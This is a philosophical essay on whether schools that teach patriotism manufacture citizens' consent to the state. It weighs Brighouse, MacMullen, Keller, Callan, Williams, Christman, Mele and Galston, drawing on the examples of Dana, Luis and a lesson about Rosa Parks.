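An American interested in her own country follows Congress and ignores the German parliament. Her verdict on Congress will probably be better informed as a result, but we can't predict it. But schools may find it hard to teach interest alone. Brighouse observes that it is hard to teach the skills of a sport without suggesting that the sport is worth playing, and a school that spends years on American history may likewise suggest that America is worth studying.

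Love of country makes people more likely to approve of how it is governed. Someone who cries at the national anthem probably supports the constitution, though many people have loved their country and detested its government.

When people presume in favour of their country's institutions, we can usually predict their verdict. Suppose Dana assumes there must be a good reason why Americans choose their presidents through an electoral college. She has an answer ready for a pollster before she has looked into anything.

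### Attachment first, criticism later

Levine thinks that love, or something close to it, should come early. In the comments on Harry Brighouse's blog post, he argues that people who form no commitment to national institutions at 8 or 11 will not bother to criticise them at 25. The psychologist William Damon has also argued that early attachment leads to later criticism. Levine allows for exceptions and says the theory has empirical support, though he names no study.

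Levine would therefore show young children the Constitution, Abraham Lincoln and the civil rights movement in a favourable light, without sanitising the history, and make lessons more analytical as pupils grow older. About half of social studies would cover the United States. He admits that this is far more than the country deserves on purely intellectual grounds, but he wants pupils to be ready to take part in its politics.

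Another commenter on the post gives an example of how an early story can help later criticism. The commenter forgets facts but remembers stories with heroes and villains, such as the one about the colonists who resisted a distant king's taxes. Someone who remembers that story can later learn that the king wanted the money to defend the colonists, and that he would otherwise have had to tax poorer people in England.

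Levine is probably right that people seldom criticise what they don't care about, but they may not need a favourable portrait to make them care. His own students became more attached to their school system after learning that it had deliberately excluded people like them. Anger can also make people care, and Parks cared about Montgomery's buses without needing a favourable portrait of them. The developmental claim is therefore a better argument for teaching students to care about their country than for teaching them to approve of it.

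A third commenter, Colin Danby, asked what schools would lose by teaching only how government works, along with national and world history. Levine replied that he supports that curriculum, except that he thinks younger children benefit from a largely favourable picture. This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about the early years of school. But Levine's plan depends on schools teaching the analytical lessons later. If a school gives Dana the favourable picture at seven and never teaches her the rest, her education is much the same as if the school had never planned to teach it.

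### Pride and shame without love

The political theorist Ian MacMullen also wants citizens to take part in politics, but he does not trust patriotic love to motivate them. Boot (2016), reviewing MacMullen's 2015 book *Civics Beyond Critics* under the same title, reports that MacMullen thinks love blinds people to their country's faults, and that schools can instil it only by presenting the country too favourably. He wants schools to teach civic identification instead. A citizen who identifies with her country feels pride when it acts well and shame when it acts badly, but she doesn't have to love it.

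Boot thinks MacMullen judges love too harshly. Henry David Thoreau and Martin Luther King both argued that people could break the law out of love or patriotism, and schools could teach that patriots stay informed and speak up. Boot also doubts that people can identify with a country without feeling any affection for it, and notes that MacMullen offers no empirical evidence that they can.

If they can, identification fits the reply quite well. Shame is a response to evidence against one's country, and Luis might feel it when he hears how hard white residents of Montgomery fought to keep the city's buses segregated. But shame is unpleasant, and people can escape it by denying that anything shameful happened. Identification may therefore distort judgment even in people who feel no love for their country.

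### A bias towards existing institutions

MacMullen also defends something much closer to teaching a verdict. He thinks it is usually best for children to hear mostly from people who support their country's existing arrangements, and he calls this status quo bias. Boot's example is teaching American children that jury trials are fairer than inquisitorial ones, in which judges lead the investigation. McDonough (2016), in *Review of Civics Beyond Critics*, adds that the bias covers only fundamental arrangements, such as Britain's parliamentary system or the American presidency. Pupils would still learn to think critically about more specific practices.

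One objection is that a country whose schools favour existing institutions will find it hard to improve. MacMullen partly accepts this, but answers that the same bias is a "bulwark against regression", since political experiments can destroy institutions that took generations to build. He follows Edmund Burke in giving some weight to the judgment of those earlier generations. He adds that unbiased lessons can also leave pupils with false beliefs, and he allows bias only where there are strong reasons to think the institution is good.

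The lesson on juries fails Hand's test because informed people disagree about which kind of trial is fairer. It also seems to do badly under P2, because a French school could use the same method, presumably with as much success, to teach that inquisitorial trials are fairer, and the two schools cannot both be right.

Limiting the bias to fundamental arrangements makes it less intrusive in most ways, but it doesn't solve the problem of consent. The pollster asks about the constitution, one of the arrangements MacMullen would have schools favour. Pupils who are free to attack the farm bill but have learned to admire the presidency are in much the same position as Gutmann's pupils, who question particular demands but not the ideals behind them.

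Still, a presumption is weaker than a fixed belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dana's school has left her 90 per cent confident that the constitution is a good one, while Luis starts at 50 per cent. Both then learn three separate facts, each of which is three times as likely to be true if the constitution is bad than if it is good. Luis's confidence falls to 25 per cent, then 10, then 4. Dana's falls to 75, then 50, then 25. Because of her schooling, Dana needs two more facts than Luis to reach the same level of confidence, but she still changes her mind.

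But if they learn only one of these facts, Dana still thinks the constitution is good and Luis does not. Most people are busy and do not look for evidence against their constitution, so a modest head start could decide many people's verdicts, and the school would have given a bad constitution the same head start.

Boot complains that MacMullen provides no data on whether biased lessons reduce critical thinking at all. MacMullen has little to defend if they don't. If they do, he argues instead that it is often right to give up some autonomy to preserve liberal democracy, and he says the same about instilling habits of obeying the law. But anyone who argues this way concedes that the lessons influence the verdict and claims that the influence is worth it.

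### Love and bad faith

The philosopher Simon Keller argues that love of country always interferes with judgment. Callan's *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (2011) sets out this charge before answering it. Bad faith, in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense, means hiding unpleasant truths from oneself or treating pleasant falsehoods as true. Callan opens with the American infantrymen of the Second World War who were sure that their country made the best tanks in the world. The few who noticed that German tanks had better guns were demoralised.

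Keller starts from a comparison with family. A man can love his father simply for being his father. But suppose he wrongly believes his loyalty is justified only if his father is better than other men. He then has a motive to misread the evidence about his father, because reading it honestly might threaten his love.

On Keller's account, every patriot is in this man's position. Patriots love their country because it is theirs, but they must also believe it has qualities that deserve their love. The journalist Rian Malan wrote about apartheid South Africa with deep personal concern but regarded its national project as rotten to the core, and Keller thinks it would be strange to call him a South African patriot. Since patriots need to think well of their country, they will tend to explain away evidence against it. Even dissidents do this, because they base their criticism on virtues they need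 the country to have.

If Keller is right, a school that teaches love of country also teaches pupils to mishandle evidence about their country. In the example of the three facts, a patriot in bad faith would dismiss each one in turn and remain 90 per cent confident.

Callan replies that "country" can mean a state or a community that lasts through generations, and that Keller shifts between the two meanings. Callan's example is Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student who was jailed in Tehran's Evin prison for dabbling in dissident politics and tortured there. She consoled herself by thinking that if she survived she would still have Iran, which her interrogators could never have. Her Iran was a tolerant and humane community that she imagined with the help of medieval Persian poets and the Spanish writer Federico García Lorca.

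Callan argues that Ghahramani's love of Iran is justified because more than 70 million people need just institutions to live decent lives, and Iranians are as capable of creating them as anyone else. Her love therefore depends on what Iran could become rather than on the merits of its state, or even of Persian poetry. That is why he thinks she can face the worst facts about its government without any threat to her patriotism.

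Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that state and community separate so neatly, because many unjust governments have the active support of a large part of their people. Costa also argues that everyone's equal capacity for justice doesn't make it reasonable to expect justice soon, and that clinging to hope can be bad faith too if the situation is hostile enough.

She finds a better counterexample to Keller in a story Callan tells about the poet Anthony Hecht, who fought in the American infantry in the Second World War. Hecht saw two of his company's machine guns kill a group of German women and small children who were approaching with white flags. His comrades spent the rest of the day making excuses, saying for instance that the women might have been carrying bombs. Hecht said that the morning left him "without the least vestige of patriotism". He had been willing to fight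 for his country, but he changed his mind about it when the evidence against it was strong enough.

Hecht's story is also relevant to MacMullen's proposal. Hecht thought his comrades made excuses partly out of guilt, which suggests that identifying with a group's actions can lead people into bad faith whether or not they love the group.

Costa also thinks that Keller's standard is too high. People, including scientists, normally interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe. This becomes bad faith when someone does it so much that almost nothing could change her mind. Pupils are not in bad faith merely for believing their teachers' false stories, as long as they can still reassess those stories later. By this standard, Dana is not in bad faith, even if her school is at fault.

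Costa, who opposes patriotic civic education, concludes that honest patriotism is possible but fragile, because it has to give way if the country turns out to be bad enough. This fragility supports the reply, since love that would end if the country stopped deserving it leaves people free to judge the country. But a ministry that wants stable support has good reason to prefer a more durable patriotism.

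Callan's defence creates another difficulty for such a ministry. Ghahramani's love of Iran did not strengthen the Islamic Republic's claim to rule her, and it helped turn her against that government. Teaching American children to love one another and the land they share would likewise leave them free to judge the constitution, but for that reason the government could not treat their love as consent. The Pledge is different because children who recite it promise allegiance to the republic.

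Loving a country may also restrict the standards people use to judge it. Archard (1999) argues in *Should We Teach Patriotism?* that valuing one's country on its own terms is in permanent tension with looking at it with detached critical reason. A patriot brought up on Lincoln's speeches can condemn segregated buses by quoting Lincoln, but may find it harder to ask whether Lincoln was right. Archard also warns against assuming that a country has one definite tradition, and a school that teaches love of the national tradition has to decide whose tradition that is.

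### Two tests for a disposition

These cases suggest two tests. In the naming test, we ask whether we have to mention a particular state to describe the disposition. In the evidence test, we ask whether someone who has the disposition would still think less of a state after learning something bad about it.

| Disposition | Must we name a state to describe it? | Does it leave room for evidence against the state? |
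|---|---|---|
| Skills of reasoning | No | Yes |
| Concern for fairness | No | Yes |
| Interest in one's own country | Yes | Yes |
| Love of the country as a community | No, though it is easy to confuse the two | Usually |
| Love of the state | Yes | Only if it is fragile |
| Presumption in favour of its institutions | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Habit of obeying whoever is in charge | No | No |

The last row shows why the naming test is not enough. Rawls describes an adult version of the morality of authority, in which the main virtues are obedience, humility and loyalty to those in command, and questioning them counts as arrogance. Someone brought up this way has no attachment to any particular state and will support whichever one she lives in.

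The evidence test also applies to dispositions that Brighouse favours. McDonough points out that in *On Education* Brighouse wants schools to form dispositions to obey the law and to take part in politics through legal channels. These seem sensible as ordinary habits, but if they were so strong that no injustice could override them, a pupil in Parks's position would have given up her seat.

The naming test is still useful as a warning. If we have to name the state to describe what its schools instil, the state stands to gain from the result, and it should have to show that the disposition leaves room for contrary evidence. A teacher could check this to some extent by giving sixteen-year-olds the full story of Parks and asking whether it changes their view of the constitution. One pupil whose view stays the same may have good reasons, but if hardly anyone in the country ever changes their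 view, whatever they learn, their schools have probably taught them what to conclude.

Lessons in reasoning, fairness and current affairs pass both tests or can meet the burden of proof, so P3 is false of them. But patriotic civic education is meant to make pupils love their country and support its institutions, and the reply defends very little of that. It justifies a different curriculum, most of which Brighouse would accept.

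Dana's lesson does badly on the evidence test because, if she later reads about another injustice, it lets her assume that the country is about to put it right, as in the story she learned. How warmly she feels has little to do with this. Luis knows how much organising it took to change the law, so the same injustice gives him a reason to ask whether anyone is organising now.

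## The reply that taught loyalty can later be examined and endorsed

Dana can later re-examine the story she learned at six. Suppose that at thirty she reads a biography of Rosa Parks and learns about the Highlander School and the years of organising. She then reads left-wing and right-wing critics of the US Constitution, thinks about it for some months, and decides that it still deserves her support. Although this is the same answer she gave the pollster at twenty-seven, and her liking for the Constitution still began with a misleading lesson, it now seems wrong to say that the school is giving the answer for her.

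The reply from later scrutiny builds on this thought. It accepts P1, and it can accept that P3 is true of many lessons for young children. It amends P2 to exempt consent that the citizen has since examined properly and decided to keep.

### The socialist and her grandmother

Brighouse himself worked out this reply. He begins with some ways people come to hold non-autonomous beliefs and preferences. Someone may coerce them until they have few realistic options, or lie to them about their options. They may stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. They may also knowingly trim their wishes to fit an unjust situation, as a stoical slave might. Schools can teach skills that help people notice and resist some of this.

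Hardly anyone reasons their way to their deepest convictions. People trust what others tell them, absorb impressions and follow hunches, and if no belief formed in these ways could be autonomous, autonomy would be very rare. Brighouse's example is a woman who became a socialist because of stories told by a grandmother she adored. If her beliefs survive her own criticism in the light of serious rivals to socialism, she then holds them autonomously, so she does not have to give up socialism to prove her independence.

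Her scrutiny has to include socialism's rivals, not just a careful rereading of her grandmother's favourite pamphlets. It must be possible for her to end up rejecting socialism.

The difference between her case and Dana's is that the grandmother never claimed a right to rule anyone based on her granddaughter's agreement, while a state that relies on this reply claims a right to rule based on its citizens' agreement. The state therefore has more reason to pretend that its citizens have examined their loyalty when they have not.

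### A curriculum for scrutiny

Brighouse proposes four elements for autonomy-facilitating education. Pupils would study the traditional academic subjects and learn to recognise different kinds of bad argument. They would study a range of religious, non-religious and anti-religious views in some detail, including how believers reason and how they regard outsiders. They would also learn how people have dealt with moral disagreement and how individuals have described converting to a faith, losing one, or reasoning their way out of an ethical position.

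Most of this would happen within ordinary lessons in subjects such as literature and history. Brighouse would also invite believers to speak to the class, because a child can neither accept nor reject a religion autonomously if she has never heard anyone argue for it with enthusiasm.

Brighouse's teachers would not try to make sure that anyone lives an examined life, just as Latin teachers do not try to make sure their pupils will use Latin in later life. Pupils would learn that people live in many different ways, but not that this variety is good.

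Brighouse bases his case for these lessons on justice rather than on what the state needs. Justice, he argues, requires that everyone have a real chance of a life that is good for them. Some children grow up in a way of life that is bad, and others in a good one that they cannot wholeheartedly accept, so both groups need a way to judge the alternatives. Shelley Burtt objects that early contact with secular alternatives may put a strong religious faith out of a child's reach. Brighouse admits that he cannot refute this decisively, but points out that many adults from secular backgrounds become lifelong believers.

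Schools owe children these lessons, so they would have to teach them even if doing so somewhat reduced support for the state. A ministry that followed this reasoning could not justify suspending the lessons until support recovered.

Someone can think well about how to live without knowing how the Senate works. Brighouse therefore adds three subjects for consent to legitimate a state: history as a social science, rival ideologies (some of them nonliberal) and political conflict. All three are on his list of what lowers the barriers to free consent. The history would cover how institutions work and how people designed and changed them. Schools cannot cover every ideology, so the aim is to give pupils practice in thinking through unfamiliar ones. Lessons on conflict would not tell pupils which way of handling it was best.

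Luis's lesson on Rosa Parks partly covers the first addition. His teacher might cover the second by asking what a communist, a black nationalist and a conservative defender of states' rights each thought of the Montgomery boycott. For the third, the class could compare boycotting the buses with suing the city, rioting, and waiting for white voters to change their minds.

### Having the chance and taking it

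Brighouse is inconsistent about whether citizens must use these skills. When he criticises Gutmann, he writes that we can be confident of legitimacy only if the values that schools instil "have survived critical scrutiny". In a footnote, he adds that concern for legitimacy suggests encouraging pupils to reflect on the values behind their institutions. But he describes his final proposal as improving the opportunity for reasoned consent "without encouraging it".

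The weaker demand is more realistic, because people are busy, and it fits his view that legitimacy comes in degrees. But the socialist made her beliefs her own by examining them. If she had known how to examine them but never done so, they would still have rested on her grandmother's stories.

Brighouse has a partial answer. A citizen who knows that the state taught her how to criticise it has less reason to suspect its motives, even if she never criticises it. This is reasonable, since a state that meant to deceive its citizens would be unlikely to teach them how to detect deception. But the teaching is evidence about the motives of the people who run the schools, and she may still be wrong about the constitution.

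We could also treat the citizens who do examine the constitution as a sample of the rest. Suppose that 1,000 citizens learned how to examine it, that 100 of them have done so, and that 70 of those still support it. Of the other 900, 810 support it. If the 900 would react to scrutiny as the first 100 did, only 630 of them would still support the constitution afterwards, so 180 people support it only because they have not examined it. The true number might be lower than 180, because people who already have doubts are probably more likely to examine it. A government that wanted to know how much of its support would survive scrutiny would need many of its citizens to examine the constitution.

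A commenter on another of Brighouse's blog posts, *Max Hastings on History Teaching* (2006), relies, as Levine does, on later lessons to fill in what early ones leave out. The commenter sees no harm in giving young children a mixture of history and myth, because schools return to the same topics repeatedly. The commenter also doubts that Brighouse's six-year-old would have understood the legal strategy behind the civil rights movement.

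The post contains some evidence that people do not always learn the fuller story later. One of the referees for Brighouse's book had supported the Highlander School for years without learning that Parks had any connection with it. If someone like that had never heard the fuller story, many people who learned the myth at six probably never will. A second commenter suggests that what we learn young affects us deeply, and that people who learn about the complications later may come to distrust authority or resist new ideas.

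Vandamme (2023), in *Why (and How) Schools Should Engage in Political Education*, also thinks political judgments become harder to revise with age, because people favour evidence that confirms their existing beliefs. Vandamme therefore wants schools to use the dozen years they have with pupils. Pupils seldom change their minds during a classroom debate, since they want to save face, but a good argument can unsettle them and lead them to revise their opinions later.

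Children may not need the myth as a first stage. A third commenter on Brighouse's post would tell six-year-olds that Parks broke the law because she decided it was unfair. This leaves out the organising, but a child who later learns about it won't have to unlearn anything.

### Finding out where a belief came from

At thirty, Dana examines the merits of the constitution. She could also examine how she came to admire it, which is the kind of scrutiny that interests Bernard Williams. His critical theory principle discounts acceptance produced by the power it justifies. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*, he turns this principle into a question people can ask about their own beliefs, namely whether they would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

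Williams wants to avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of its origin. He describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction" and thinks many beliefs that unwilling pupils acquire in compulsory schools pass his test.

To show how a belief might fail, he imagines people at the bottom of an unequal society who think its distribution of power is basically just. They notice that they think so only because members of the more powerful group, whom he calls the instructors, trained them to. They then notice that the instructors are entitled to teach this only if the system is just, so the instructors' authority cannot be a reason for thinking that it is. Finally, they see that the instructors would probably believe in their own authority even if the system were unjust, because it benefits them. The instructors may be sincere, but their pupils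 no longer have any reason to believe them.

Mathematics lessons do not have this problem. Schools would have no obvious reason to teach long division if it did not work, and the lessons show pupils how to check their answers. By contrast, a school board might want children to hear the story of the tired seamstress in Dana's lesson whether or not it was true, and the lesson does not show how anyone could find out. Luis's lesson was just as compulsory, but it mentions meetings and leaflets, which leave records that he can look up.

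If the school story is Dana's only reason at twenty-seven, she should abandon her verdict once she understands where it came from. At thirty she has other reasons, and Williams's test no longer counts against her. The test therefore supports the reply, provided that her new reasons would be enough to justify the verdict without the old feeling.

The loyalty drug also fails the test, since a person who supports the government only because of what it put in her water has no reason to continue. However, Williams points out that crude manipulation may stop its victims from ever wondering whether their society is just. We then have to ask what they would think if they understood their situation properly, and it is hard to say what "properly" means. Almost anything will pass if they keep all their present beliefs while they reflect, but if they have to adopt an outsider's beliefs, the test adds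 little to the outsider's own criticism. Williams proposes a gradual process that starts from what people already believe, often with a prompt from outside.

This kind of scrutiny is easier when a state has to explain itself. In his later work on legitimacy, Williams argues that a state owes a justification to everyone it claims authority over, including children. He thinks free speech matters in the first place because it lets citizens and others find out whether the state has met this demand.

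Aytac argues that the principle condemns too much. Sometimes a state's power over one group leads a different group to accept its claims. A white child in Montgomery in the 1950s, for example, might have identified with the city's rulers because segregation put her in the favoured group. Her acceptance would have depended on the police coercing other people. Aytac would call this a bias rather than a case of domination, which is a problem for Williams, who used the principle to detect domination. It is less of a problem for the manufactured-consent objection, because P2 concerns whether the method would have worked for an undeserving state, and in Montgomery it did.

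### What a school could say openly

Rawls suggests another kind of scrutiny, of institutions rather than individual beliefs. In *Political Liberalism* he asks that citizens know the principles behind their institutions, and that the full justification for those principles be available to anyone who wants it. A just society should not depend on its members' illusions about how it works. Edenberg notes that Rawls expected this openness itself to educate citizens, because they would see how their rights follow from the idea that they are free and equal.

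We can apply this demand, known as publicity, by imagining that teachers tell their students what they are doing. Luis's teacher could explain every choice she made without spoiling the lesson. Dana's teacher would have to say, "I have left out the training and the leaflets because you might like your country less if you knew about them." Few children would then hear the story as she intended.

A loyalty drug might work just as well if the government announced it publicly, as coffee keeps people awake even if they have read about caffeine. The Pledge is also entirely public, and repetition may strengthen a feeling in children who know exactly what the repetition is for. If publicity only required that a method could work in the open, it would rule out Dana's lesson but allow the drug.

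Rawls's version also requires a justification that citizens could accept as free and equal people, and it is hard to think of one for drugging them. But the government's openness makes very little difference here, because the objection would be just as strong if the drug were secret.

### Christman and Mele on a person's history

Philosophers of autonomy disagree about whether a person's present attitude to her upbringing can settle whether her commitments are her own. John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, makes competence and the capacity for self-reflection central to autonomy. He sees a difficulty, because this seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

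His later book, *The Politics of Persons*, sets a less demanding standard. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person is autonomous on this account if sustained reflection on her way of life, including how she came by her commitments, would not leave her alienated from it. She does not need to be psychologically able to give up her commitments, or to have other ways of life open to her, since some commitments define people so completely that this would be an unrealistic demand. To be alienated from a commitment, she must do more than doubt it. She must feel that it is foreign to her and want to be rid of it.

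A lifelong patriot who could not imagine being anything else might therefore be autonomous. Christman is more lenient on this point than Brighouse, who expects people to consider serious alternatives.

Suppose Dana finds out what her teacher left out. If she shrugs and says that everybody starts with simple stories, she passes Christman's test. If she feels tricked and wishes she could lose the warm feeling, she fails, even if she has concluded that the constitution is excellent. Two people could have the same lesson, read the same books and reach the same verdict, yet differ in autonomy because one minds the omission more. This may be right if we want to know whether someone is at home in her own life, but it is a strange result for a theory of consent, because a government would become legitimate more easily if its citizens were easy-going.

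Alfred Mele holds that a person's history can make them non-autonomous, however they now feel. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagines two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, after years of careful thought, has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her life she thoroughly approves of it. Mele argues that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, although their present attitudes are the same. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life, and she cannot shed the values they gave her. Her approval does not make her autonomous, because it comes from those same values.

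A woman who learns that the government has been giving her a loyalty drug might say that she is delighted. The drug resembles what the dean did in Mele's example, and Mele's view explains why her delight should not reassure us. Christman can answer that the drug distorts her reflection, so her contentment does not count. But he then needs a way to tell distorted reflection from sound reflection, and her feelings cannot provide it.

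Mele's view is harder to apply to children. Beth had settled values and the ability to assess them, and the brainwashers bypassed both. At six, Dana had little of either. If every lesson that a child cannot yet assess bypasses her judgment, then so does teaching her to find bigotry repellent. If no such lesson does, Mele has no objection to the tired seamstress. It seems more sensible to ask whether the lesson left Dana able to reconsider it when she was older.

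| Test | Drug still working | Dana at 27 | Dana at 30 | Luis at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighouse: has her support survived serious rivals? | Perhaps, if she can still reason well | No | Yes | Only in part |
| Williams: would she have reason to keep it if she understood its origin? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publicity: could the state explain its method openly? | Yes, but could hardly justify it | No | No | Yes |
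| Christman: would she reflect on its history without alienation? | Perhaps, unless the drug distorts her reflection | Depends on how she feels | Depends on how she feels | Probably |
| Mele: is it free of a history that bypassed her judgment? | No | Unclear | Probably, since she was able to give it up | Yes |

The publicity test gives the same result for Dana at twenty-seven and at thirty because it applies to what the school did, which her later reading cannot change. The other tests apply to Dana herself, so her consent can become free while the lesson remains objectionable. The reply therefore does not help a ministry that wants to keep such lessons. Nor can the ministry take credit for Dana's free consent, since she reached it through her own reading.

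### When the school trains the critic

At thirty, Dana still reads and reasons with abilities she acquired at school. A state that can shape its citizens' loyalties can also shape the standards by which they later examine those loyalties. If this circularity objection succeeds, a citizen's scrutiny is no more independent of the state than her original loyalty was.

A commenter on Brighouse's post about Max Hastings gives an unintended example from a conservative part of South Carolina. Pupils there learned to judge Thomas Jefferson by the language of liberty. They compared him with George Washington, who arranged to free the people he enslaved, and with Benjamin Franklin, who became an abolitionist. They also learned about Richard Nixon as a bad example, to show why the country needs a free press and the separation of powers. The commenter saw nothing troubling in these lessons.

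Those pupils did learn to criticise. But they can say that the constitution works both when a president obeys the law and when he breaks it and reporters expose him. Someone who had learned only this could be a formidable critic of politicians without being able to name anything that would count against the constitution. Brighouse's Tes column quotes the historian Gary Nash, who observes that some historians want to teach the American past "warts and all" because they think this nurtures love of country. Teaching a country's faults is not enough to show that pupils' scrutiny could lead them to judge against the state.

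In its most general form, though, this argument repeats the no-baseline argument and would make all judgment unfree. People can also use their abilities to scrutinize those who taught them. A girl who learned arithmetic at school can use it to discover that the school is overcharging her for lunch.

A more specific answer comes from Williams's contrast with mathematics. The circle is a problem when pupils have only their instructors' word for what they are taught. A school can break it by giving pupils evidence and critics that it does not control. This is a good reason to expose pupils to nonliberal ideologies and to visiting speakers who believe what they say, as Brighouse insists. He quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that it is not enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers. A communist who visits Luis's class may bring a different idea of what a constitution is for, as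 well as different conclusions.

Vandamme adds that schools should teach politics only where the school system is partly independent of the ruling party and teachers are free enough not to be its spokespersons. Even there, Vandamme supports only teaching that empowers citizens to pursue their own ends, and opposes teaching that molds them, whether by defending existing institutions or by attacking them one-sidedly.

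Independence from the ruling party is not enough to meet the objection, because all the main parties may revere the same constitution. Even a teacher whom no minister can dismiss may have grown up with the story of the tired seamstress. Families are an obvious outside check, but Vandamme thinks children mostly absorb their parents' politics by imitation, and cites a survey in which 61 per cent of French parents said they rarely or never talked politics with their children.

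So whether the school's training is circular has to be settled case by case. One way to test this is for a teacher to describe a foreign senate in which one province has as many seats as another with nearly seventy times its population, and ask the class whether this is fair. She could then point out that roughly the same is true of Wyoming and California in the US Senate. If pupils condemn the arrangement abroad and excuse it at home, but cannot say what the difference is, their school has taught them to criticise every state except their own.

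### Whether a liberal state may teach this

Some liberals worry that a state would exceed its authority by teaching children to examine their deepest commitments. Rawls's political liberalism avoids relying on any contested view of how to live, whereas comprehensive liberalism starts from one, such as the view that an autonomous life is best. Edenberg reports that Gutmann and Callan think this distinction makes little difference in the classroom, because even Rawls's modest civic education would affect children in much the same way as a comprehensive liberal one. Gordon Davis and Blain Neufeld reply that teaching children about basic political institutions is quite different from teaching them how to live.

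Edenberg thinks the distinction can survive if schools teach respect and reasonable disagreement but do not require pupils to accept Rawls's principle of legitimacy. Pupils would learn the reasoning behind the major religions and moral theories and see that people with other views need not be stupid or wicked. A Catholic school could teach this while presenting Catholicism as true.

Edenberg applies Brighouse's objection to lessons that present Rawls's principle of legitimacy as the only acceptable one. A government that supervises the curriculum would be teaching children a single account of what makes governments legitimate, which might leave them less inclined to criticise its use of force. Libertarians can respect other people as free and equal, and so can philosophical anarchists, who deny that any state has a right to be obeyed. Edenberg would therefore have pupils study several theories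 of legitimacy.

Brighouse's three additions seem acceptable by this standard, because they concern political institutions and his lessons on rival ideologies are close to what Edenberg proposes. The autonomy-facilitating lessons are harder to defend, because they equip pupils to compare religions and ways of life. Brighouse argues that he relies on a claim about knowledge rather than a moral ideal. The claim is that rational evaluation is a more reliable guide to living well than other methods. But many religious parents reject this claim, and he accepts that showing the policy to be neutral may have little practical effect on its opponents.

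The reply to the manufactured-consent objection requires only that schools teach students to examine political matters. A school could teach Dana to examine the constitution without discussing her religion. But it could not promise her parents that she wouldn't go on to examine her religion too, because, as Gutmann argues, people use largely the same skills to think about politics and their own lives.

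Edenberg's advice also applies to the objection, since P1 is a contested claim about legitimacy. Pupils who studied several theories would learn Brighouse's view that a state needs their free consent, as well as Rawls's and the anarchist's. Luis would then have to decide whether his answer to the pollster could give the state any right to rule him.

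## The reply that free judgment needs a stable state first

A defender of patriotic education can argue that a state protects its citizens' free judgment by protecting itself. Suppose Luis reads the anarchists and tells a pollster that the constitution doesn't deserve his support. The courts protect his right to say so, the police would stop a neighbour from attacking him for it, and taxpayers paid for the school where he read the books. If the state collapsed, he would still have opinions about government, but much less chance to form them freely.

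A1. People can judge their state freely only if they are safe and have rights such as freedom of speech.

A2. They will remain safe and keep those rights only if a state that protects them lasts.

A3. Such a state lasts only if most of its citizens are loyal to it.

A4. Few people become loyal by reasoning.

A5. So the state must teach loyalty if its citizens are ever to consent freely.

This reply is an objection to P4, which says that a state must not undermine its own legitimacy if it can avoid doing so. The blunt version is that a state's survival matters more than its legitimacy, much as some liberals hold that justice does. The subtler version is that legitimacy matters but P4 is self-defeating, because a state that stops teaching loyalty so that this generation can consent freely may not survive long enough for the next generation to consent to it.

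A1 is too strong as stated, since Zarah Ghahramani judged Iran's government clearly from a cell in Evin prison. But P1 requires the free consent of most citizens, and few people have Ghahramani's courage. A1 and A2 are plausible as claims about most people, so the dispute is mainly about loyalty and how people acquire it.

### Galston on sharing the burden

Galston's version starts from fairness. As Brighouse explains, it is a special case of Locke's argument that a state may require people who accept its benefits to help maintain the stability those benefits depend on. Citizens want to keep as much freedom of conscience as they can. The state owes it to them to preserve the conditions for that freedom, so it must preserve itself and may teach children the virtues that keep it going.

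Galston gives a shorter version in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism*, a reply to the political theorist George Kateb, who thinks patriotism is a mistake. Kateb concedes that people can treat one another morally only because government provides security. Galston infers that any beliefs and traits that help government provide security are civic virtues. He also finds it reasonable for immigrants from poor and violent countries to feel grateful to the United States for taking them in and to want to serve it.

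Unlike a seven-year-old born in Ohio, the immigrants chose to come and can compare the country they left with the one they found. The child has received the state's benefits without accepting them in any sense that would create a debt, and Brighouse notes that Galston's argument leaves out what the state owes to children.

It is also unclear why her share of the burden should include a feeling. She can pay taxes, serve on juries and obey the law without loving her country. Galston also needs to show that people will not do their share unless they are loyal. That is a claim about how people behave, so an argument from fairness cannot establish it.

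The idea that order comes first goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English civil wars. Rawls (1987) describes in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* how Hobbes appealed to people's fear of death and their desire for a comfortable life to justify obedience to any effective sovereign, even an absolute one. Hobbes didn't believe that people were so selfish, but thought the assumption accurate enough for his purpose. On this view, people obey because the alternative is worse, and they need not love their country.

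Locke supports Galston's premise about shared burdens but not his conclusion about state schools. The Claremont Review of Books' *Locke on Morality and Liberty* contrasts Hobbes's state, which dominates families and schools, with Locke's, which leaves education entirely in private hands. Locke wanted parents to instil habits that would control their children's behaviour for life, and *Liberal Impediments to Liberal Education* (2009) notes the apparent tension between this advice and his emphasis on consent. But if parents form the habits, the state has not produced the consent it relies on.

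### MacMullen on obeying the law

Ian MacMullen offers the fullest defence of A4. As Boot explains, the dispute is old. Liberals have tended to hope that citizens will obey the law because they have thought about it, while republicans follow Rousseau, who warned that people will evade laws that do not reach their hearts. MacMullen sides with Rousseau. He thinks a reasonably just democracy needs nearly everyone to comply with the law, and that anyone who relies on reasoning alone to achieve this "expects people to be both geniuses and saints".

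Hippe (2016) explains in *Civics Beyond Social Science?* that people would have to be geniuses because the point of a law is often hard to see, especially if it exists to coordinate large numbers of strangers. They would also have to be saints because someone who does see the point can still persuade herself that her own case is an exception. MacMullen therefore wants children to learn that they should normally obey the law, to trust that it may have good reasons they cannot see, and to acquire a habit that makes breaking it uncomfortable. The stories they hear would routinely present obedience as admirable and lawbreaking as almost always wrong.

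MacMullen admits that some people brought up this way will obey unjust laws and oppose civil disobedience when it is needed. He criticises Galston for neglecting such drawbacks, but he thinks they are often worth accepting.

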